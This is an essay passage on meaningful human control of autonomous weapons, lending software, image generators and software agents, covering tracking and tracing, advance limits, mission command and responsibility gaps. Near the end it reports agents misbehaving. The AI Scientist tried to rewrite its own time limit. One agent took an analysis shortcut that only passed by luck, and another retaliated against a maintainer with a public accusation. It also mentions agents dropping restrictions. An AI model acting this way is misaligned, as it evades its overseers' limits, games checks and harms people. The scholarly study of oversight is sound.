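An engineer could retrain the program on more varied pictures. Another remedy is to change the surroundings so that the hard cases never come up. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may still be under meaningful human control on a road that cyclists cannot enter. Whether a system is under this kind of control therefore depends partly on where it is used.

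### The drunk driver and the tracing condition

A driver who is drunk enough cannot respond properly to reasons at the moment of a crash. People still blame the driver, because the driver chose to drink while knowing that they would drive. People would not blame the driver if somebody had drugged their tea or tampered with the brakes.

Philosophers call this tracing, and they usually apply it to one person at two moments. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to many people and the machines between them. Under their tracing condition, what a system does must trace back to at least one of the people who design or use it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

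The same person has to meet both requirements. A weapon's programmers might know exactly how limited it is but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that they will answer for it but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody is acting in bad faith, because no one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

Tracing also gives people duties before anything goes wrong. A pilot who flies with an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the cockpit will let them do what they may have to do. They can do this only if the designers have made the system open to such checks.

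Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking and tracing necessary conditions for meaningful human control. People lack that control if either condition fails, but they may also lack it when both are met. Later writers have often treated meeting both as enough.

### Control without an operator, and in a bad cause

The theory contradicts the view that a person must decide each attack. Mark Roorda had argued that commanders keep control of an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and means, even if no operator takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control from far away and long beforehand, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. It includes whether the weapon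 can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take over its software. A general can be made responsible by an order without understanding these things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven largely sided with critics such as Asaro about the weapons of 2018, because they thought those weapons could not track the reasons that the laws of war require.

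Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow for control in the service of bad aims. A commander might know that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and use it for an unlawful attack because it gives a military advantage. They say that this attack meets both conditions, since the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander knows what it will do. This seems right, because war criminals would have an excuse if the commander did not count as being in control. But it is hard to reconcile with a condition about relevant *moral* reasons, and one of the main objections to the theory starts from this problem.

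### Four properties and a map

An engineer cannot work out what to build from the two conditions alone. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, including van den Hoven, proposed four properties to design for. They applied these properties to a self-driving car whose driver must always be ready to take over, and to hiring software.

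In the hiring case, candidates record video answers to set questions. A program scores their facial expressions, words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity. It learned to do this from interviews with the firm's current employees and from those employees' annual evaluations. The employer chooses a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the candidate receives an explanation of any score.

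To begin with, the system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which a car *can* drive itself, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to also specify what a system *ought* to be used for. A hammer, for example, can serve as a weapon but ought not to. In hiring, designers would have to weigh both the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the candidates' interest in presenting themselves as they choose. The group accepts that moral boundaries will stay blurred, and that people may conclude that machines should not be used for some decisions.

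People and machines also need compatible representations of the task and of each other. If the driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software treats the driver as steering, the car is in danger. The hiring program may likewise use a different definition of competence from the employer's. Its creativity score could turn out to measure how much an applicant's face resembles the faces of people who got good evaluations last year. As in the snow example, the program would then be relying on an irrelevant feature.

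A third property is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A car that warns its driver at the last second leaves the driver with full authority but hardly any ability. The same is true of a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs what a program recommends.

Finally, the machine's actions and people's decisions should be linked in both directions. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and anyone who investigates an outcome should be able to find the decisions that led to it. This means keeping records, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. They regard the four properties as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

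*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) provides a kind of map of everyone involved in a system. At the centre are the machine, its user and perhaps a remote supervisor. Around them are the designers, the people who train users, and the setting in which the machine works. Governments, regulators and the wider public are further out. Those near the centre improve control by learning from experience, while those further away improve it through deliberate changes, such as a software update or a new law. A hospital with a program that diagnoses patients would use the map to decide whether the physician, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible, and when a physician must approve a diagnosis before treatment. It would also use the map to have the program alert a physician when its confidence is low.

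Both proposals make tracing much more practical. Calvert describes work on automated cars that scores how much control each person involved can exert. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture in the framework, and leaves the technical design of systems that follow human reasons out of scope. This is a large gap, because a company could name a responsible person at every point on the map and still have a program that relies on snow instead of human reasons.

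### The reasons people have and the reasons they ought to have

"Human reasons" can mean motivating reasons or normative reasons. A motivating reason is the belief and desire that move someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the action. Someone who takes an umbrella because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp asks which kind a system should follow. Engineers need to know because a car that follows its driver's intentions is a different product from one that does what the driver has good reason to do.

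Veluwenkamp argues that the system must follow normative reasons rather than motivating ones. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, because the addict wants a high and believes that the drug will provide one. But the addict cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping, so Fischer and Ravizza would say that the addict lacks guidance control. If the theory of meaningful human control gets its plausibility from their theory, it must also be about good reasons.

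On this reading, a commander who orders an unlawful attack can still count as being in control. The weapon alone would appear to fail the tracking condition, because it does not respond to any of the good reasons against the attack. But the system also includes the commander, who could have recognised those reasons and called the attack off. Guidance control requires only a mechanism that would act on good reasons in some circumstances, and people who knowingly do wrong usually have one.

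The philosopher Atay Kozlovski (2025) raises a different difficulty in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. In the paper's example, a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, intending to gamble away a child's college fund. A car that followed only good reasons might refuse, and many people would find such a car intolerable. The designers could use the moral domain to exclude the choice of destination from what the car evaluates. They could also answer that respect for an adult's choices is one of the good reasons, though it is harder to say whether it still outweighs the others when the adult is an addict and the money is for a child.

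Veluwenkamp also points out a problem with the normative reading. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reasons. If the driver, the designer and the legislator all share the same reasons, the fact that a car follows those reasons doesn't show which of them controls it. Defenders of the theory of meaningful human control could deny that all moral reasons are shared, or go back to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone determine who is responsible. That seems the best of the three options, since tracing was always the part of the theory that identified particular people. But tracking then becomes a standard for how well the system behaves and no longer connects it to any particular person.

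### Human-like control with no human present

Scott Robbins points out that the tracking condition can be met without any person taking part in a given decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to human reasons "no matter how many system levels" separate a person from the result. Robbins takes this to mean that the control must be human in style, in the sense that chess commentators call a move "human." A computer could play such a move. Robbins is inclined to think that machines with human-like control are neither possible nor desirable.

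The theory's second condition, tracing, requires a person who understands the system and knows that they are responsible for it. A machine that followed human reasons perfectly would still not be under meaningful human control if no such person existed, so the theory does not leave people out altogether. But that person may be an executive who understands the lending software very well and has never heard of the applicant it turned down. Asaro wants somebody to consider whether a rule is fair to the individual it affects, and tracing does not require anyone to do that.

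Defenders can accept this, because they set out to prevent unreasonable risks and gaps in responsibility, not to ensure that someone thinks about each case. But as machines get better at following reasons, the theory gives less and less support for keeping people involved in individual decisions. In some cases, more automation would mean more control. If a driver stops responding, a car that pulls over serves the driver's wish to get home alive better than one that keeps sounding an alarm.

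### When the reasons run out

Tracking seems to assume that the relevant reasons, once weighed, favour one option. Kozlovski argues that they often do not, and calls this reasons underdetermination. The standard example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, yet they are not exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter, and for most people it would not.

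A commander whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages and bad conditions could negotiate, punish the leaders, or do some of both. Justice, deterrence and reconciliation favor different responses. A program could assign a number to each consideration and compute the best response, but the numbers would make the choice look more precise than it is, because several responses are defensible. The program's output would then depend on a tie-break that no reason supports.

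Several refinements do not remove the problem. Following only normative reasons does not help, because those are often the ones that run out. A moral domain narrows the range of reasons but can leave a tie among those that remain. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have proposed ordering reasons by how close they are to the action, from "steer left now" to "get home safely" to the norms of society. A car could then follow the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. If a driver took the wheel and failed to slow down for an obstacle, the car would take control back.

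Kozlovski objects that this scale needs a common unit for measuring reasons, which may not exist. That is not quite fair, since the rule only needs to put reasons in order, not measure them. But this order doesn't rank two reasons at the same distance, and in the mutiny, justice and reconciliation are about equally remote from any particular command.

Tracing is also harder. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another, and gives the first patient's younger age as the reason. The doctor can confirm that age is an acceptable consideration, and Kozlovski thinks this may be enough to make the doctor accountable. It is not enough to make the doctor answerable, because other considerations favoured the second patient and the doctor cannot say why age outweighed them. The choice also does not clearly express the doctor's own values. A hiring manager who follows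 a biased system without knowing about the bias has a similar problem, except that the hidden reason is a bad one.

A person can still be in control when reasons do not settle a choice, as the person who chooses the clarinet is. Fischer and Ravizza never required reasons to settle everything, so the defenders could weaken the tracking condition to require only that a system stay within the options that the reasons permit. But they cannot easily explain who makes the remaining choice when a program, rather than a person, breaks the tie, since it may be that nobody does.

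Kozlovski discusses three approaches but leaves a solution to later research. An organisation can make a vague standard more precise in advance by choosing one of several reasonable readings. A person can commit to one of the options, which on Ruth Chang's view creates a new reason in its favour and is part of how people shape their own lives. Designers can also have the program make no recommendation when the reasons do not settle the matter. That would make the program much less useful if such cases are common, and Kozlovski says that how common they are in practice still needs study.

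Of these, commitment fits the idea of human control best, because it lets people decide what reasons leave open. But it depends on the program detecting ties. A program that scores every case doesn't show which ones are ties, so a score of 71 against a pass mark of 70 looks decisive even when the reasons don't settle the case.

### The bank under the theory

For the bank officer with 200 recommendations a day, the theory suggests that changing the facts and seeing whether the outcomes change is a better test than the override rate. The bank could copy ten files in which the software recommended refusal and add to each a fact that ought to reverse the result, for example that the applicant missed payments during a month in hospital and has since repaid everything. If the software changes its recommendation in six files and the officer corrects one of the other four, the bank as a whole responds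 to seven good reasons out of ten, one more than it would without the officer. Whether seven is enough depends on a threshold, which the theory does not set.

The bank should also run the test in the other direction. If changing only an applicant's postcode changes the recommendation, the software may be relying on a detail that correlates with past outcomes but is not a proper reason for the decision.

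Tracing requires a person who understands the software and accepts responsibility for it. The officer may accept responsibility but probably knows little about how the software works. If the bank bought the software from a supplier that regards lending decisions as the bank's responsibility, the bank is in the same position as the programmers and the commanders, and in a similar position to the German lenders who relied on SCHUFA's scores. The bank can meet the requirement by appointing a head of credit who knows what the software can and cannot do and answers for its results. On this theory, that person would have a better claim than the officer to be in control. With 2.4 minutes per file, the officer has more authority than ability, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would have the bank either give the officer more time or hold the officer responsible for less.

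Some cases would remain in which the reasons don't settle the choice, such as whether to lend to a dull but steady bakery or a promising new firm. Suppose that 20 of the 200 applications each day are of this kind, or 5,000 over a year of 250 working days. Different loan officers would settle them in different ways, but the software may settle them all in the same way. If it always favored the steady business, a town could slowly lose its new firms without anyone having decided that it should. The bank's directors could prevent this by stating which kind of borrower they prefer in close cases, so that the preference would at least be theirs.

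### Whether the theory fits the illustrator

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote about moral reasons and responsibility for harm, but the illustrator who picks one of 120 generated images has harmed nobody. If the picture turns out to defame someone, the theory applies easily enough. The illustrator chose it, could see what it showed, and knew that others might object, so the outcome can be traced to a person who understood it.

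The theory has to be stretched somewhat to apply to credit. As Kozlovski notes, its proponents use "reasons" loosely, to cover goals, plans and intentions as well as moral considerations, so an illustrator's artistic aims could perhaps count. The choice of the final image then tracks those aims very well, because the illustrator would have picked another image if it had suited them better. The content of the image tracks them only in part. The image would have shown a wolf if the illustrator had asked for one instead of a dog, but the tilt of the dog's head and the shadow under its jaw may not depend on anything the illustrator wanted.

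In art, moreover, almost every part of a work involves choices that reasons don't settle. No reason requires a shadow to fall one way rather than another, so the painter simply decides. A careful bank tries to reduce the choices left open in this way or assign them to someone, but in a picture they may be most of what makes it one artist's work rather than another's. A theory about following reasons does little to identify who made those choices.

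## The view that control can be set in advance

Nathan Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that a person can control a machine by deciding beforehand where, when and on what it may act, even if nobody can call it back once it has started. The main example is an off-the-loop weapon. On this view, such a weapon can be under meaningful human control even though no person decides each attack and the weapon does not respond to moral reasons.

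### The thermostat and the shot in the air

Wood begins with an office thermostat. Its owner sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it turns the heating on and off without further instructions. The owner plainly controls it. If a colleague who may fall ill in a cold room is coming for a meeting, the owner has a moral reason to turn the heating up, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. Wood says that an owner who forgets to turn it up has failed the colleague but has not lost control of the thermostat. So a system can be under control without meeting the tracking condition, which requires it to respond to the relevant human reasons.

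Defenders of the tracking condition can reply that the owner is part of the system and could have remembered the colleague, so the system as a whole could have responded. The two sides would disagree more clearly if the owner could set the thermostat only at seven in the morning and the colleague turned up unannounced at noon. Nothing in the system could respond then. Wood would presumably still say that the owner controls the thermostat, and the defenders would have to deny it, at least for that afternoon.

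Wood also separates having control from using it well. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air does not control where the bullets land, but does control the gun and uses that control with criminal negligence. Chance effects alone do not destroy control, since otherwise a gust of wind would destroy a marksman's. Wood's view seems right about blame, because the shooter has no excuse. But campaigners who ask for control over attacks care about where the bullets land, so control over the gun alone would not satisfy them.

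### The policy loop and the tank hunter

On Wood's account, the rules are what a person has to control. Sean Welsh drew the underlying contrast, between a policy loop and a firing loop, in *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*, published in The Conversation in 2016. Someone decides whom, where and how to attack in the policy loop, and the weapon applies those rules in the firing loop. The Patriot anti-missile system has people in both loops, because programmers enter the targeting rules and the system fires only after someone presses a button. An anti-tank mine has people only in the policy loop.

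Wood holds that the policy loop is the one that matters for meaningful control, but Welsh wanted people in both loops wherever the pace of battle allows. He also wanted a ban on taking them out of the policy loop.

Wood works through the example of a weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Whoever launches it should therefore keep it away from farmland, or send it at night, when the tanks are still in the field and the farmers are not. (Farmers sometimes harvest at night, so the planner has to know the season as well.)

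The planner can also limit the weapon's payload and range. A weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a block of flats, and one with a five-mile range cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The planner can have the weapon switch itself off after an hour, give it a list of markings it must not strike, or require matching readings from several sensors before it fires.

Agreement between sensors is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the radar and the microphone each mistake one harmless vehicle in ten for a tank. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about only one vehicle in a hundred. But a bulldozer is large, loud and heavy, so if the radar mistakes one for a tank, the microphone probably will too. A camera would help more, and Wood suggests adding one where tanks and bulldozers are likely to be in the same area.

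Control set in advance works best when the planner knows who and what will be in the area. This may be why limiting the early Brimstone missile to a marked-out search area did not satisfy the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

### Is control over individual attacks a ban in disguise?

Wood calls the demand that a person directly control each attack a "ban in disguise", because it sounds like a condition for using autonomous weapons but excludes all of them by definition. It would also exclude defences that few people object to, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could react. Wood thinks it might even prohibit a shell that scatters many small warheads, because nobody can foresee exactly what each one will hit.

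The word "disguise" hardly fits campaigners who, as Wood acknowledges, have also openly called for a ban. The objection also does little to weaken Amoroso and Tamburrini's version of the strict view, which allows supervised missile defence as an exception.

The objection also depends on how large an "attack" is. Wood points out that in the laws of war the word can cover a concerted operation as well as a single strike. If campaigners used it that way, an officer who planned one launch against the tanks in one valley would have controlled the attack, and the campaigners' demand would no longer amount to a ban. Heather Roff, in a 2024 article that Wood quotes, denies that meaningful human control ever meant "direct physical control" and says it concerns processes and rules that people create and govern. That is close to Wood's own position, though Wood lists Roff's 2016 briefing with Moyes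 among the disguised bans.

In April 2026, the chair of the UN expert group proposed a middle position. In a summary quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), the chair asked states to keep a weapon within a defined perimeter and ensure that it cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters. These are the kind of advance limits Wood has in mind. But the chair also asked that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time, so the proposal would not allow a weapon that cannot be recalled.

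### Extending a will or offloading it

According to Wood, a system extends a person's will if that person knows how to use it well enough to reasonably foresee its results, and knows how to narrow the possible results by limiting the system or its use. Launching the system is not enough by itself.

The results may still include a mistake. Suppose an officer sends the tank hunter to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, takes precautions, and knows that it might still hit a bulldozer. If it does, the officer was in control and is responsible. Wood compares this to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may be inside.

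A will-offloading system leads people to put its judgement in place of their own. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets to an analyst. The analyst sees the recommendation first, which influences any thinking that follows, and an analyst who trusts the software more than their own judgement may stop judging altogether. Wood thinks that such a person controls nothing, even if they make every final choice. Whether decision-support software has this effect depends largely on its design and on how organisations train its users.

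This view reverses the usual ranking of who has more control. An officer who launches a weapon that cannot be recalled may be in control of it, while an analyst who approves every target may have no control.

Wood considers the reply that a senior officer who sets the parameters of the recommending software does the same thing as one who launches a weapon. Wood answers that whoever launches the weapon must think through the whole engagement beforehand, knowing they will soon lose control of it, whereas people consider the software's recommendations only after it has made them. This is a good point about the analyst, but the senior officer may have thought just as hard as the person who launches the weapon. It seems better to say that the same system can extend the will of the person who sets it up while replacing the will of the person who works with it. Wood describes the distinction as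 only a first look, which leaves room for this amendment.

### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "control" with "command". In the Australian doctrine they follow, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is the narrower task of seeing that orders are carried out. They draw on "mission command", a practice going back to the Prussian army, in which commanders tell their subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to work out how. They want to treat capable robots as subordinates of this kind, with the human commander still accountable for the result.

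Devitt (2023) introduced the phrase "advance control directive" in *Meaningful human command*, modelling it on the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A commander would sign a directive that states which missions a machine may carry out, in what conditions, at what risk and on whose responsibility. The commander would prepare by rehearsing in simulation, which would slow down a cyber defence that works too fast to follow and speed up an undersea patrol on which almost nothing happens.

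Devitt admits that patients' advance directives often make little difference to the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and people struggle to imagine the choices they will face. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will keep to the terms set for it. But if the problem is that circumstances change, a machine that keeps to an outdated plan does not solve it.

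The same problem arises in a story Hepworth and colleagues invented to illustrate their proposal. A commander puts a wounded soldier on a robot vehicle, tells it to stay hidden, and orders it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without an answer. The commander approves when the message arrives.

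Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and a good human driver would surely do the same. But the limit did not hold when the commander was out of reach, which is when a limit set in advance matters most. If the vehicle were a tank hunter and the limit were the edge of a farm, Wood's argument would depend on the limit holding.

A government minister is the civilian counterpart of the commander. A minister who answers to parliament for a visa refusal sets the policy but has probably never seen the file, and few people find that strange. This gives weaker support than it seems to for the view that control can be set in advance, because ministers also have to answer for officials who ignored the policy. Answering for a decision therefore does not show that someone controlled it. Ministers also rely on officials to notice when a case is unlike any the policy was written to cover. A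 machine that only applies rules will miss such cases, and one that detects and acts on them is using discretion that nobody fixed in advance.

### Machines that learn and agents that choose their own steps

Wood's argument requires that a person can foresee roughly what the machine will do, so Wood rules out weapons that keep learning in the field and insists on narrow limits of time and place instead of open-ended tasks. Yet one version of the thermostat uses machine learning to get better at detecting how warm its owner feels. That may be harmless, because the thermostat is learning how to reach a temperature the owner chose. A weapon that revised its own criteria for identifying a tank would be changing its target, and people would then have lost the policy loop. The UN experts' final report no longer rules out such changes.

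Software agents are a harder test. An agent in this sense is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its user gives it a goal, and it may work for hours, choosing its own steps. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action, because they let the agent decide how to do the job. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out routine analyses.

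In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the agent would have passed if the team had checked only the output.

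*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. The scientists did not control this analysis by that definition, because they got the right number by luck. Wood's test supports the same conclusion, because they had not foreseen the shortcut or set a limit that excluded it.

The team could have excluded it by spelling out the method. Passi and Singh call this "steering", or fixing an agent's permissions, budget and instructions before it starts. The team argued about how much to spell out. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the form of the result. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. The supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution"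 into the task, so that the scientists would have done the thinking they meant to test in the agent.

Ordinary users face a similar choice. If they write down every detail that matters, they keep control but do much of the work the agent was supposed to save them. The study covers one laboratory and shows how advance instructions fail, but not how often. Its scientists also had reference answers for comparison, which people using agents for new work usually lack.

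Agents can also get around the limits that people set. Wood writes that if a weapon is programmed to deactivate after an hour, we may assume it will, unless something breaks. Passi and Singh recall that the AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024, had a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A physical limit, such as a small fuel tank, is safer than a limit in code that the machine can rewrite.

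*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes agents that did not follow rules set beforehand, and one that did something its user had probably never thought to forbid. After the person in charge of a software project rejected this agent's code because an AI wrote it, the agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) uses 1,800 runs to investigate how an agent can keep its task but lose the restrictions on it, for example when its software summarizes a long record and leaves them out.

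The longer an agent works alone, the less its user can foresee. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, calculate how many steps an agent can take between checks. Suppose each step has at least a 95 per cent chance of being right if all the earlier ones were. The chance that a run of *L* steps is entirely right is then at least 0.95 to the power *L*. To guarantee at least a 50 per cent chance of this, *L* can be no more than 13, since 0.95¹³ is about 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ about 0.49. For 100 unchecked steps, the guaranteed chance is only about 0.6 per cent.

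Adding checks can raise the risk of leaving an error in place, because each check is another chance to miss something. If each check has a 99 per cent chance of repairing whatever is wrong, the risk that at least one of eight checks in a 100-step task leaves an error in place is at most 3.8 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for a single check at the end. But a check at the end cannot undo a step such as deleting the only copy of a database, so Li and colleagues want checks before any irreversible action. They think software can do much of this checking, but people must keep the authority to set and revise the goal.

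Li and colleagues also prove that no general method can certify in advance that a system will keep its goal forever. For any computer program, an engineer could build a system that runs the program and switches to a new goal if the program ever finishes. A method that could always tell whether such a system would keep its goal could also tell whether any given program will finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do that. The proof concerns all possible programs and an unlimited future, so it does not rule out certifying a weapon that runs out of fuel in an hour. But it suggests that much of the strength of Wood's argument comes from missions being short, and that the argument is weaker when a user leaves an agent with an open-ended task.

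### A lending policy and a detailed brief

Wood expects the argument to hold for insurance assessors and artists, so it should also hold for a lender and an illustrator. At the bank, the directors who set the lending rules would be in control, provided they understand the software and can foresee roughly whom it will refuse. For the officer who signs 200 recommendations a day, using the software is probably will-offloading.

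The directors could let the software approve small loans to applicants with high scores and send every other application to the officer. If that settles 160 of the day's 200 applications, the officer has 40 left, with 12 minutes for each instead of 2.4. With the extra time, the officer would probably make more decisions personally than before, despite signing fewer.

The directors' foresight is limited, however, because past loans show how many approved applicants failed to repay but not how many refused applicants would have repaid. The bank could learn that only by lending to some applicants it would otherwise refuse, as an experiment. The directors may therefore think their rules work well because they can't see which refusals were mistakes. Even a policy with foreseeable results does not meet Asaro's demand that someone ask whether the rule suits the particular applicant. A bank also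 has little reason to rely on advance limits alone, because it can suspend its software at any time, whereas an army may have no way to call a missile back.

Suppose the illustrator writes a single 600-word brief instead of writing 30 prompts and picking one of 120 images. The brief specifies the dog's breed and pose, the direction of the light, the colours and the space for a headline. By Wood's test, this illustrator has more control than one who picks from many images, because the result is closer to what the illustrator foresaw. The generator still determines whatever the brief leaves out. Running the same brief ten times would show roughly how much that is, since the differences between the images cannot come from the brief. The features they share may come from the brief or from the generator's tendencies, and the illustrator could find out which by changing one line at a time.

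Like the scientists, the illustrator has to decide how much to spell out. A longer brief leaves fewer choices to the generator, but describing every shadow in words may be harder than drawing it. Even if the generator follows the brief exactly, the illustrator may not be the author, since someone who commissions a portrait can also say exactly what they want.

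## The view that control is the wrong test

People often demand human control because they fear that otherwise nobody would be to blame when a machine does harm. Some philosophers think this fear is confused, or at least exaggerated. Critics of oversight rules add that putting a person nominally in charge tends to protect whoever built or bought a bad system.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

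Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, set out the standard version of the fear. The argument starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns their house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

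Machines that learn while they work upset this arrangement. Imagine a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was to cross, and avoids any that look difficult. It then drives into a hole. The technician on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars. More careful programming could not have prevented every such error, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

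Matthias does not think a human supervisor can always solve the problem. A remote clinic might use a program to diagnose lung cancer because it has no pathologist who could check the results, and software that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower handles too many variables for anyone to follow. Matthias also thinks that society cannot give up such machines and will therefore face harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. The argument is mainly about machines that keep learning while in use, but it also applies to a neural network that has stopped learning, because nobody can directly read what the network has stored.

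Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses the responsibility gap to argue against autonomous weapons. He adds the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them like vermin and leaves their families with no answer about who killed them and why.

Sparrow then rules out each candidate for blame in the case of the autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Its programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets, and they become less responsible for its actions as it learns to choose for itself, much as parents stop being responsible for children who have left home. A commander is responsible for artillery shells that land off target, but Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish a commander for the actions of a weapon that chooses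 its own targets. The aircraft itself could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that people could pity. But then its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be little point in sending it to spare soldiers.

Human approval does not necessarily make it clear who is to blame. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose screen shows icons that software has labelled as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but if a label is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame for firing. A loan officer who relies on a score is in much the same position.

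### Whether there is a gap

Sparrow's argument assumes that the commander does not control whether the weapon does harm. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) rejects this because the commander decides whether to send the weapon at all. If it had stayed in its hangar, the soldiers would have lived. On this view, commanders can be responsible simply because they are in command, even if nobody directs the attack.

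Himmelreich keeps control as a condition of responsibility but argues that a modest amount is enough. That amount may be too little in some cases. Suppose a commander had excellent evidence that the aircraft would spare anyone who surrendered. The commander controlled whether it took off, but that hardly seems enough to make them responsible for a war crime.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, complains that people who believe in responsibility gaps rarely specify when they occur. Suppose an engineer builds a vehicle that nobody can control or predict once it sets off, and sends it out without trying to reduce the risks. If it injures bystanders, the engineer is plainly to blame, however independent the vehicle was. So is someone who knows about a high risk and ignores it, or who wants the harm to happen. A gap can therefore arise only where everyone took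 proper care, and Königs asks what the machine's autonomy is supposed to excuse in those cases.

Sparrow's bombing example can be adapted to meet this challenge. Suppose the designers tested the aircraft thoroughly and the commander checked the results, so nobody was careless, but the aircraft still killed the soldiers despite having full information about their surrender. Believers in the gap would call this a crime for which nobody is responsible, while sceptics would call it a terrible accident. Much of the dispute is about which description is better.

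Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, side with the sceptics. Sparrow observes that a human who bombed those soldiers would immediately face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think this is the wrong comparison, because a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child than a soldier. When a toddler hurts someone, they argue, nobody thinks blame is missing just because the toddler isn't blameworthy.

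Sparrow also compares such weapons to children, specifically child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them and are too young to be blamed. Sparrow concludes that nobody should send them to war. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could agree, and add that whoever does send them is to blame for it. Someone can be indirectly to blame in this way even when the person who did the harm has an excuse, as a saboteur is when the driver of the sabotaged car hurts someone.

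They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what a machine did, although nobody can be blamed for it. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So whenever blame is fitting, someone can be blamed, which contradicts the definition.

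This argument works against the definition they chose. Königs defines a gap more cautiously, as a case in which nobody is responsible because of the machine's autonomy, and that involves no contradiction. Sparrow's argument is also unaffected, because it concerns what an army owes people before it attacks them. An army might wrong its enemies by using a weapon that nobody could answer for, even if it turned out afterwards that nobody deserved blame.

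Daniel Tigard also denies the gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As John Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), there is no gap if responsibility leads back to people, and if it does not, the demand for someone to blame was misplaced. A bereaved family might feel that the second half restates their complaint, that no one is responsible, instead of answering it.

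Tigard thinks people can respond to harm by acting against designers and users, or by correcting the machine. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) objects that correcting a faulty network does not stop developers from releasing unsafe ones. Vallor and Vierkant make a stronger case for the sceptics in *Find the Gap* (2024). They point out that we hold people responsible even though people often lack full knowledge and control of their own actions, and that this is justified partly because it helps people become more responsible. If they are right, Matthias set the standard of control too high.

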